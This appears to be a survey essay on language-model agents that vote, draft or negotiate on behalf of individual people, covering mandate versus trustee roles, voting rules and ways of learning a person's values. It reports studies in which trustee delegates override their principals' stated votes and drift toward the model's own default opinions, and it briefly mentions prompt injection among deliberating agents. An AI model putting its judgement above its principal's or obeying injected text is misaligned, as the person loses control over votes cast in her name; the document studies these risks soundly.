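# Language-model agents as simulated delegates for individual people

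## What a simulated delegate is and what it can be asked to do

A simulated delegate is a software agent that acts for one identified person in a decision that many people make together. It runs on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It can predict how its person would judge a proposal, draft text for them, or bargain with other people's agents. Much of the interest in such agents comes from the fact that towns, organisations and countries face more decisions than their members have time to think about.

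Suppose a town asks its residents about every planning proposal, about forty a year. One resident talks with an agent for an hour. It asks what she thinks of the buses, whether she would accept taller buildings near the station, and what she would give up for lower rents. Four months later, the council proposes to build flats on a car park. She never reads the proposal. Her agent compares it with her interview transcript, predicts that she would support it, and votes for it on her behalf. She can look up the vote afterwards and complain about it.

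The resident is the agent's principal, the person it stands for. Most of the difficulties with delegates arise in her case. The interview may not have covered parking, in which case the agent filled the gap with what people of her age and district tend to think. She may have changed her mind since the interview, or she might have formed a new view if she had read the proposal. Even if the agent predicts her view correctly, it is still an open question whether a prediction should count as a vote.

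### Language models and voting rules

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a question with a plausible answer. The text a user gives it is the prompt. The simplest way to make a delegate is to describe the person in the prompt and ask what they would choose, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, built such prompts from Brazilian data. One describes a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree, living in Rio de Janeiro, who preferred action against tax evasion to more privatisation. They used the prompts for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on chosen examples to change some of its internal numbers, in this case about 12% of them.

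Predictions of many people's preferences still have to be combined into one decision. A voting rule is a procedure that does this, taking everyone's preferences and returning a result. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Theorists define properties that a good rule should have and work out which rules have them. Under the Borda rule, for example, a voter's first choice among m options earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 + 0 points, b gets 1 + 2 and c gets 0 + 1, so b wins.

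The choice of voting rule matters because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Delegates that reproduced these rankings perfectly would produce the same cycle.

### Predicting, drafting and negotiating

Predicting a judgement is the narrowest task for a simulated delegate. It is given a set of options and picks the one it predicts its principal would prefer. Anyone can check the choice by asking the principal, so errors are easy to count, which is probably why most of the early work focused on this task.

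A delegate can be asked to draft text when there is no fixed list of options to rank. Social choice theory usually assumes a short, fixed list, such as the candidates in an election. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) notes that many policy questions don't come with one, and presents an algorithm for drafting statements that represent a population proportionally. Citizens' assemblies on climate policy or electoral reform, for example, have to write recommendations. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a related criticism of schemes that collect people's preferences in order to design an algorithm. Using the example of student assignment, it argues that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. A delegate that can only rank options is no help to someone who dislikes all of them, but one that drafts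 text is harder to check. A resident can read a draft and say whether she would sign it, but she would sign many different drafts, and she may never learn of a better one that her agent failed to write.

In a negotiation, the delegate gives something up. Say that the resident's agent votes for the flats in return for another agent's support for a night bus. Whether she would accept depends on how much she cares about each, which a record of her yes and no answers does not show. She has also never faced this offer, so there is no earlier answer to compare the deal with. A negotiating delegate needs to predict what its principal would accept, and other agents can exploit any weakness in its predictions.

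### Mediators and simulated populations

A mediator, which is easy to confuse with a delegate, is an AI system that drafts common text for people who take part themselves. The Habermas Machine is a mediator, whereas HABERMOLT has agents write and rank statements on people's behalf. People can object when a mediator misrepresents them, which is a considerable safeguard but not a complete one. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from a 2023 deliberation in the United Kingdom to simulate prompt injection, an attack in which a contributor words a text to change how the model processing it behaves. Such attacks can amplify one opinion or suppress another. Delegates that read each other's messages are vulnerable to the same attacks, and the people they represent are not watching the exchange.

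A simulated population has no principals. Political campaigns have begun to run focus groups of AI-generated voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed the researcher Claudio Novelli about when they should. Novelli distinguishes a digital twin, which copies one individual, from a synthetic population, which copies only the statistical distribution of some qualities. He thinks a synthetic population is probably acceptable for a party's internal brainstorming but far too risky a basis for deciding whether to enter an alliance. An error in the synthetic population would mislead the party about voters without depriving any particular voter of a vote.

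Researchers use simulated people in a similar way. The agents in *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) govern an artificial society and have invented backstories that include formative traumas. In *A replica for our democracies?*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025) propose using digital twins to try out designs for deliberation that would be expensive or ethically awkward to test on people.

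A delegate must not only model a real individual but also act for that person in a decision, and its obligations come from acting for them. Gudiño-Rosero also built agents from the legislative records of Swiss lawmakers and had them deliberate, party by party, to test whether the resulting statements covered more of each party's internal range of views than its official communications did. Each of these agents corresponds to an identified politician, but none acts for that politician in a decision, so they are not delegates.

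### The moral parliament

Before anyone could build a simulated delegate, philosophers imagined delegates for moral theories, which would bargain over how to act when one is unsure which theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, a blog post on work with Toby Ord, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The egoist delegates win most votes. The utilitarian delegates give way on nearly everything in exchange for what they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks.

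*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the idea with a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% confidence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, at 50% (30% plus 20%). In a parliament of 100 delegates, 60 strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win, but they concede that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

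Delegates bargain in the belief that the parliament uses proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A bloc of ten then has bargaining power, because every vote it moves changes the odds, and a majority has a reason to offer it concessions. In fact, the parliament chooses whichever option gets the most votes. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates never learn this because the delegates are imaginary.

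That stipulation fails once each delegate speaks for a living person. An operator could give software agents a false account of the voting rule, but their principals would eventually learn the real one, and those in the majority would see that their agents had made unnecessary concessions. Most voting systems also create an incentive to misstate one's preferences. Newberry and Ord note that they could stipulate this incentive away too, but people who instruct a delegate do have it. Seats would also be allocated differently, since Newberry and Ord give each theory seats in proportion to confidence in it, while residents of a town would normally expect one delegate each.

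The largest difference is that a person, unlike a theory, can complain about what her delegate did. If the utilitarian delegates concede too much, nobody is wronged. *Polymath style attack on the parliamentary model*, an online discussion, contains an intermediate case in which one contributor describes a parliament of simulated versions of a single person, each extrapolated along a different path of development. Even there, no member of the parliament corresponds to anyone who could protest. The resident, however, can say that she would never have traded the car park for the night bus. If she is right, her delegate made a mistake about her and she has a claim to some remedy.

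### From simulated voters to personal delegates

People were simulating politics by computer long before language models. *SimPolitics* (McKelvey, 2026) traces the practice from the 1960s to the late 1980s, when consultants, academics and peace activists built simulations to win campaigns, predict coups and forecast the future. A campaign simulation serves the campaign, but virtual democracy took the step towards delegation. It learns a model of each person's preferences from example choices, then holds a vote among the predictions.

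Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied the idea to self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. They used about 18 million choices that 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website made about whom such a car should spare. Their procedure collects comparisons, learns a model of each voter, merges these into one summary model, and uses the summary to pick an outcome when a dilemma arises. Merging the models saves time in an emergency, but it means that the individual models don't vote on the dilemma itself. They would have been poor voters anyway, because each was learned from so few choices. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which argues for consulting each model separately, reports only 13 comparisons per respondent.

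Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, also pooled people's judgements, using them to weight patients. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the resulting weights broke ties between plans that matched equally many patients. Noothigattu and colleagues object that a weight learned this way measures only how often people prefer one patient to another. If nine people in ten would choose the younger patient, it does not follow that the younger patient is worth nine times as much as the older one.

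The food-rescue project of Lee and colleagues comes much closer to a delegate. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops to charities, and its dispatchers had been sending 70% of donations to 20% of the recipient organisations, often for convenience. Twenty-three donors, volunteers, charity workers and staff began building models of their views on who should get the food, and fifteen finished every session. They chose between pairs of possible recipients so that a program could learn their priorities. They could also write their own scoring rules, and those who did picked whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every model ranks the recipients and the Borda rule combines the rankings. On historical data, this improved equity by sending more donations to recipients in greater need, without hurting efficiency, which the team measured by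 distance. The people who eat the food had no models, and charity staff spoke for them, partly because 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details.

Each of these models could be wrong, and how much the errors matter depends partly on the voting rule. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the same project, each voter made about 100 comparisons and the models predicted roughly 90% of pairs correctly. The paper treats a predicted ranking as a noisy copy of the true one, with probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ lies between 0 and 1. It then proves that if two options' true average Borda scores are far enough apart, the predicted vote keeps them in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters and ε can be as small as one likes if the gap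 in scores is large enough. The risk of a reversal therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. A large family of rules based on pairwise majorities lacks this guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which even clear margins flip.

The proof multiplies the voters' error probabilities together, so it needs the errors to be independent. Assuming independence is a reasonable simplification for small models each trained on one person's choices, but much less safe for delegates that all run on the same language model. A bias in that model pushes many votes the same way, and adding voters does not cancel it.

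In January 2018, César Hidalgo proposed a similar scheme for legislation, called augmented democracy. Each citizen would have a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on a bill before parliament. Users could correct their twin, withdraw their data, or switch to another prediction algorithm on an open market. In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to common questions, Hidalgo argues that direct democracy fails because people lack the time and attention for it. In Madrid, a city of millions, only a few proposals on the participation site drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding experiments, and he thought the software of the day was inadequate.

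Language models removed part of that obstacle, since they can read a proposal as written. In the Brazilian study, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models, all old by 2026 standards. The best predicted about 77% of choices correctly and the next best about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Half of the volunteers supplied the training data and the other half the test questions. Unlike a delegate built from the resident's interview, the models therefore had no earlier choices from the people they were predicting, and relied on details such as age, education and politics. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates, which is some evidence of the shared errors that the Borda result assumes do not occur.

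### The order of the work

Someone who wants to give the resident a delegate, and then to seat it beside her neighbours' delegates, has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. What does the delegate owe her? It could keep to what she has said or would say, or it could act on a judgement of what is best for her.
2. How does it learn her values, and what must an interview, a survey or a set of records contain before it can predict her view of something new?
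3. How often does it choose as she would, given that she does not always repeat her own answers?
4. Can an algorithm draft a short list of statements that leaves no large, like-minded group without one, and does the guarantee survive when an error-prone language model does the drafting?
5. Can many delegates write and rank one common text that their principals would accept?
6. Can they trade votes or spend money without giving away what their principals would have kept?
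7. Why should a resident on the losing side accept the result, when none of her neighbours need have read the proposal either?

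## Deciding what a delegate owes the person it stands for

Suppose the council next proposes a charge for driving into the town centre. The resident told her agent that she is against new charges of any kind, so it can easily predict that she would vote no. But she has no car, and the money would pay for the bus she takes to work. Her delegate could vote no because she would, or yes because the charge would probably leave her better off.

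A delegate in the mandate role votes as the resident would, while one in the trustee role votes for what it judges best for her, even against her stated view. A designer has to choose between the roles early, because the first requires predicting the resident's answer and the second requires predicting what the charge would do to her life.

### Burke and Pitkin on representatives

Political theorists have argued over this choice for centuries. The best-known defence of the trustee role is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after a colleague told the voters that their instructions should bind their member of parliament. Burke agreed that a representative should give great weight to voters' wishes and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative who gives up his judgement to their opinion "betrays, instead of serving"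 them. Making law takes reasoning, he said, and binding instructions settle the matter before the reasoning starts and can leave the decision to people three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

That objection applies rather well to a delegate that votes based on a four-month-old interview, since the resident gave her opinions before the council made its proposal. Burke also argued that parliament is the assembly of one nation, whose members should not promote a local interest that is plainly opposed to the good of everyone else. This argument is less useful to a designer, because a delegate in the trustee role looks after one person.

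The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Andrew Rehfeld distinguishes representatives by whose good they aim at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions such as losing an election. Burke aimed at the good of the whole country and relied on his own judgement, whereas a trustee delegate aims at the good of its principal and relies on the judgement of a language model, which cannot be voted out of office.

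Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is still the usual starting point in this field, thought both sides were right. A representative must really act, yet the person represented must in some sense be acting through them. She wrote that the representative must promote the principal's interest in such a way that the principal "does not object to what is done in his name" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The principal's wishes need not cause each act, but they must always be potentially relevant to it.

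Pitkin also denied that representing someone, even a single person, means imitating them. In her example, someone attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Faced with a decision, Jones would give up trying to work it out and probably choose badly, but nobody thinks his representative should do the same. A delegate that predicted Jones's behaviour perfectly and acted on the prediction would repeat his mistake. The example also suggests a way to combine the roles. A principal can tell her delegate to use its own judgement on certain subjects, and it then acts as a trustee on those subjects because she asked it to.

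### When the principal has no view

Often the resident will have no view for a delegate in the mandate role to follow. She may never have thought about whether the town should build a heat network, for example. The delegate could predict what she would say if asked, but her answer would depend on the wording of the question and what she read first. Whoever chooses the wording and the reading is already exercising judgement on her behalf, which is most of what a trustee does.

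Household energy is a good subject for studying this, because few people have settled opinions about tariffs or when to run appliances. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would answer energy questions as they would. He notes that on an unfamiliar topic it is hard to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to form it. Most of the 12 came to think that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. When people and agents then answered the same questions separately, the match was mixed, and the agents were noticeably more decisive. Pitkin's condition that the principal does not object is weak protection here, because someone without a view of her own may accept whatever her delegate offers.

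Language models also tend not to notice when a preference is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 could tell when a person's stated rankings left a question open. Suppose the resident ranks 21 improvements to the town and puts a night bus first. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would give up the other twenty to get it. On questions like this, the models nearly always assumed that she would, following the rule that the bundle with the best item wins, and they seldom flagged the rule as an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "not enough information" as an answer, the models detected more of the open questions, but on one type of question Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose that answer even when the rankings did settle the question.

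A delegate can also decline to take part. The agents in *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where agents deliberate for their users, join a discussion only if they judge that their memory of the user is sufficient. This rule seems sensible, but it depends on the ability that Hosseini and colleagues found to be poor. Asking the principal is safer. All of Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, although some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. But asking about all forty proposals a year would use up much of the time the delegate was supposed to save.

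Even a person with firm views may not share them fully with a delegate. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models two teammates who each choose how much of their preferences to reveal to their digital representatives. In equilibrium they reveal only part, so the team's decision can differ from the one they would have reached in person. The representatives still leave the team better off overall if deciding in person takes enough effort.

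People's views also change while a decision is being made. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents interviewed 746 people in the United States and then spoke for them in discussions about how to divide a budget for AI safety. Between the start and the end of this process, people's own preferred allocations moved by 13.9 percentage points on average. Some of that movement is probably just people answering the same question differently the second time. The rest is a problem for the mandate role, because a delegate that sticks to the interview may defend a position its principal no longer holds.

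### How the choice of role changes votes

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how far the two roles diverge. They use the standard vocabulary of political theory, so the "delegates" in their title are agents in the mandate role. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with short biographies, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The votes covered fifteen policies. Ten were on contested issues, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage, and five were on issues where experts largely agree, including vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. Each policy came in two opposing versions, so that a model could not score well just by tending to say yes. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku cast the votes, in versions that newer models have long since replaced.

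For the mandate vote, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. For the trustee vote, it estimated how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it gave a score for each of six five-year periods, and the team combined the scores with a discount:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The trustee votes yes if U is higher when the policy passes than when it fails. At α = 1 all thirty years count equally, and at α = 0 only the first five count.

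A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score:

U(α) = α·u_short + (1 − α)·u_long

The meaning of α is reversed in this formula, so a high value favours the short term. One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the policy passing at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the policy failing at 75 and 50. The weighted score is 70 − 15α for passing and 50 + 25α for failing, so the trustee's vote switches to yes when α drops below one half.

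A vote can also reverse for reasons other than taking the long view. Margaret, another invented voter, is a staunch Republican in poor health. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored the proposal 85 and 90 if it passed and 50 and 40 if it failed, so she votes yes whatever the value of α. Her vote changed because the model's reasoning as trustee was all about her security, in terms of money, health and family, and left out the belief in self-reliance on which it had based its prediction.

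The team also asked each model for its default position, meaning whether it would support a policy with no voter in mind. On contested policies, these defaults leaned liberal. The trustee votes moved towards them:

| Model | Agreement with its own default, mandate role | Agreement, trustee role weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
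| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. But the shift was not always towards the default. On whether to let race and gender count in hiring and admissions, Claude Haiku's agreement with its own default fell from 57% to 26%.

Much of the change came from Republican and low-income profiles. On contested policies, votes cast for Republican profiles matched the model's default 19% of the time in the mandate role and nearly 62% in the trustee role. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for profiles earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. If a town gave everyone a trustee delegate of this kind, the delegates would overrule many Republicans but change few Democrats' votes.

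The case for the trustee role rests on the other five policies, where the trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' positions. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception. As a trustee, it cast 97% of its votes for raising tariffs on most imports and, when the team reworded the question, 100% of its votes for keeping tariffs low. Fulay and colleagues suspect it was not capable enough to produce stable scores.

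It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trustee role. The models' default opinions on these five subjects almost always matched the experts' views, so a model that drifted towards its own defaults would have produced the same result. Separating the two explanations would require policies on which a model's default is wrong and the experts are right.

The invented voters are adequate for comparing the two roles. Each model read the same biographies in both, so the instructions must have caused the difference in its votes. But because Margaret is invented, nobody can check how she would have voted or whether the pension was good for her. The study therefore cannot show that the mandate votes were accurate or that the trustee votes served anybody. Without interviews to draw on, the models based their mandate predictions mostly on party, income and circumstances, and a language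 model may well exaggerate how reliably Republicans vote along party lines. If so, some of the 43-point shift among Republicans comes from an exaggerated starting figure.

Even so, the results are a good reason to make the mandate role the default. Burke's defence of independent judgement assumed that each member of an assembly would bring their own, but trustee delegates running on one language model would all bring the same judgement, and a shift like the one on immigration would decide the vote. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of such delegates could concentrate power among model providers, and they think people should at least know when an agent departs from their preferences. The trustee role seems easiest to defend when a principal has asked for it, on a subject she has chosen.

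### Matching outcomes instead of words

A delegate's text is harder to check than its vote, because the delegate will almost never produce the exact sentences its principal would have written. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for judging such text in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a delegate need not be exactly as likely as its principal to write any given message in any given situation, because some features of a message make no difference to what happens next. If the resident writes in long sentences and her delegate in short ones, she may lose nothing. But judging a delegate by how closely its individual messages resemble hers is too lenient, because a trained model only approximates its principal and discussions have several rounds. A slightly wrong comment in one round changes the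 draft that everyone responds to in the next, so errors that look harmless one message at a time can add up.

Their alternative is to judge the delegate by what happens when its messages go through a mechanism, meaning whatever procedure turns people's contributions into an outcome. They define three kinds of equivalence between a delegate and its principal:

- Same words: in every situation, both have the same probability of producing each possible message.
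- Same next step: for every mechanism under consideration, and every allowed way of scoring a stage of the discussion together with the messages sent there, one round with the delegate has the same expected score as one round with the principal.
- Same result: over the whole discussion, the expected payoffs from the final outcome are the same.

A delegate that meets one of these standards also meets the weaker ones. If the designer allows every possible mechanism and scoring rule, "same next step" becomes as strict as "same words", because some scoring rule will reward the phrasing that the delegate failed to use. In their proof, Jarrett and colleagues imagine a delegate that always writes in one fixed style and a scoring rule that gives a point for any other style. The delegate fails that test but can still produce the same result if style doesn't affect the payoffs people expect, so the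 "same result" standard accepts delegates that the other two reject.

They then turn this into a measure, which they call representativity:

R(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

π* is how the people themselves behave, and π̃ is the same group with delegates in place of some or all of them. τ is a mechanism, ω is the outcome it produces, and Q gives each person's payoff from that outcome. E stands for the average over everything that chance might affect, and L measures the gap between the two averages. The measure takes the largest gap over all the mechanisms and payoff functions the designer has allowed. Despite the name, a low value is good, and zero means that the delegates are equivalent to the people.

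Suppose the resident would have written, "I support the flats if the disabled parking stays." Her delegate writes, "No objection to housing there, provided they keep the disabled bays." A mediator reads the comments and drafts a joint statement. With either version, the statement says that the council should build the flats and keep the bays. If she values that outcome at 80, the gap is 80 − 80 = 0.

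Suppose instead that the council sorts comments into support, neutral and against, and keeps conditions only from supporters. The resident's own comment counts as support. Her delegate's counts as neutral, so the council drops the condition and removes the bays, an outcome worth 30 to her. The gap is now 50, so the delegate that represented her faithfully under the first mechanism represents her poorly under this one. R takes the worst case, so it is also 50 if the designer has to allow for both mechanisms.

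Features of a delegate that seem stylistic can affect outcomes. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents speaking for invented people. Agents told to write longer messages moved the group's budget closer to what their person wanted, as did agents told to be less cooperative. A delegate that expressed its principal's opinion correctly but more briefly than she would have could therefore reduce her influence.

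Representativity is a standard for the mandate role. If L is an ordinary distance, it counts a gap even when the delegate wins the resident a better outcome than she would have won for herself. By this measure, whoever goes to the conference for Jones should do only as well as he would, even if he would do badly.

### The experiment with British participants

To test whether a language model could come close to this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used records from the Habermas Machine, the mediator mentioned earlier. Groups of three to five people in the UK had each considered a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Everyone wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a consensus statement, everyone wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The records covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people.

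The delegates wrote only the critiques, and people still gave their own opinions on the question, which made the task much easier than speaking for someone from the start. The team fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained on discussions involving 1,828 people and tested on 462 others, with no question appearing in both sets. For each new person, the prompt contained their opinion on the question, the draft statement, and their opinions and critiques on other questions. The smaller model did much worse when demographic details replaced the person's writing on other questions.

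One test question concerned a tax on large fortunes. The real participant agreed with some tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. Without fine-tuning, the small model's response attacked the whole idea and added a revenue figure of £45 billion. After fine-tuning, its response agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, but left out the participant's one reservation. The large fine-tuned model's response agreed and kept the warning about people leaving.

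In the overall results too, fine-tuned models gave people's real critiques a higher probability than the same models did without fine-tuning. When PaLM 2, a much larger language model, compared generated critiques with real ones, those from the large fine-tuned model scored nearly as well as the real ones.

They then ran the mediator again with the delegates' critiques in place of the real ones, and compared the revised statements. The payoff was a separate model's estimate of how much each participant would agree with a statement. Critiques from the models without fine-tuning led to clearly lower payoffs. Critiques from the fine-tuned models reduced payoffs little or not at all, whether the models replaced one person in a group or everyone.

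In PaLM 2's comparison of the statements, even the worst model fell just 13% short of the best possible score when a delegate replaced only one person, but the shortfall was 30% when delegates replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the smaller shortfall to the mediator, which they had seen disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest. A bad delegate can therefore pass the equal-outcome test because the mediator ignores it. Under that test, any delegate would represent the resident perfectly if the procedure always ignored her. The definition guards against this by taking the worst case over many mechanisms, but the experiment tried only one.

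Models supplied both the payoffs and the comparisons, so no participant judged the delegates or the statements they led to. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the real test. They intended their delegates for simulating procedures before anyone uses those procedures, and did not recommend the delegates as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision. They showed that a fairly small model, given a person's opinion and a few examples of their past writing, can write a critique with roughly the same effect as that person's own.

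### Words spoken in someone's name

Suppose the resident's delegate saves the disabled bays by arguing that disabled people cannot be expected to manage on a bus. The resident, whose brother uses a wheelchair, finds the argument insulting. She got the outcome she wanted, so the gap in payoffs is zero, but by Pitkin's standard she still has a complaint because she objects to what the delegate did in her name.

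The mathematics can cover her case if the payoff depends on the delegate's messages as well as the final outcome. Wording she cares about then affects the payoff, and fewer delegates count as equivalent to her. If she cared about every word, only a perfect copy would be equivalent. Most people probably care about much less, such as avoiding a few arguments they would never make and keeping some facts about themselves private. A designer could ask about these limits in the interview and have the delegate respect them even when breaking one would win a better deal.

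People may also value taking part in a discussion, apart from its outcome and what is said on their behalf. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. But they were more satisfied when they personally joined a discussion with AI agents, rating it 7.6 out of 10 against 6.9 for being represented. Their answers about accuracy and wording explained almost none of that difference. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and another reported having no agency in the discussion despite the interview.

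## Teaching a delegate one person's values

An hour's interview covers only a few of the proposals that the resident's council will make. Her delegate has to infer her answers to the rest from other information about her. Its designer chooses where that information comes from and how to store it, and both choices affect how often the delegate misjudges her answer.

### What a delegate can learn from

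| Source | Cost to the resident | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education, party and similar details | A minute | Gives her the views of people like her |
| Past votes and choices | None, if a record exists | Few people have one, and it gives no reasons |
| Survey | Minutes to an hour | Covers only what its designers thought of, and tired people answer carelessly |
| Long interview | An hour or two | Describes her in general without settling particular decisions |
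| Reading or chat history | Privacy | Shows what interests her more than what she supports |

Demographic details are easy to collect, but they reveal little about an individual. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how well language models predict the ways a person's answers differ from the average. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from every person's answer and from the model's prediction, then calculated how much of the remaining variation in people's answers the predictions explained. With no information about the person, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of it. Demographics raised the figure to 2.2%, and a long record of earlier surveys raised it to 4.4%. People are inconsistent, so no method could reach 100%, but about 61% of the variation was stable when people from the same pool answered a set of questions twice.

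Delegates may do better than these figures suggest, because they mostly deal with policies. In one of the datasets, a smaller model recovered about a quarter of the part of a person's answers that was stable and specific to them on ten policy questions, but less than 1% on 29 questions about other topics.

A model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a person's survey answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended parties to respondents in a German election survey. It recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the study's expert model did, and hardly ever recommended either of two left-wing parties.

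Interviews have a better reputation, largely because of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews to predict people's survey answers. The results in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) are much less encouraging. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly with the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 40.7%.

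To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the errors on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of the errors, it found nothing in the transcript to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcript contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation described in only nine of 782 pairings of a person with a question. The interviewer had asked open questions on ten psychological themes, and people had described their fears, values and ways of coping, which are relevant to most dilemmas but rarely show which option a person would choose. The resident's interview covered buses, rents and tall buildings, so it was at least closer to the decisions her delegate would face.

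Past decisions are probably better evidence. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modeled individual homeowners to predict their reactions to advertisements for windows and doors. Adding a person's response to one similar advertisement improved predictions of their ratings. But most people have left few political decisions on record. Gudiño-Rosero could draw on votes, speeches and documents from 2003 to 2023 for the Swiss lawmakers mentioned earlier, whereas the resident votes by secret ballot.

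A person may well have months of chatbot conversations that a delegate could learn from. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with a chatbot for several weeks and then, in two-hour interviews, examined the portrait of their values that it had drawn from the chats. Using existing conversations takes no extra time from the person, but someone who mainly asks for recipes and help with emails may never have mentioned an issue such as housing.

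### Prompts, memories and trained models

A designer can store information about a person as text in the delegate's prompt. That person can read the text, correct a sentence and take it to another provider. But the model has to process all of the text for every decision, and may still fail to act on it.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compact method, which turns a person's survey answers into 32 numbers and uses them to steer an unmodified language model. On questions from the World Values Survey, this was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than putting the same answers in the prompt, but the two methods were about equally accurate on questions that divided people. The method takes less computing power to run, but the resident could not correct one of the 32 numbers the way she could correct a sentence.

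An agent with persistent memory keeps notes between conversations and updates them, as HABERMOLT's agents do. Its typical failure is to act on a preference the person no longer has. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on six months of generated conversation, in which users mentioned events in their lives but not how those events had changed their preferences. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. This was true of every model, and the best answered correctly only 52.8% of the time.

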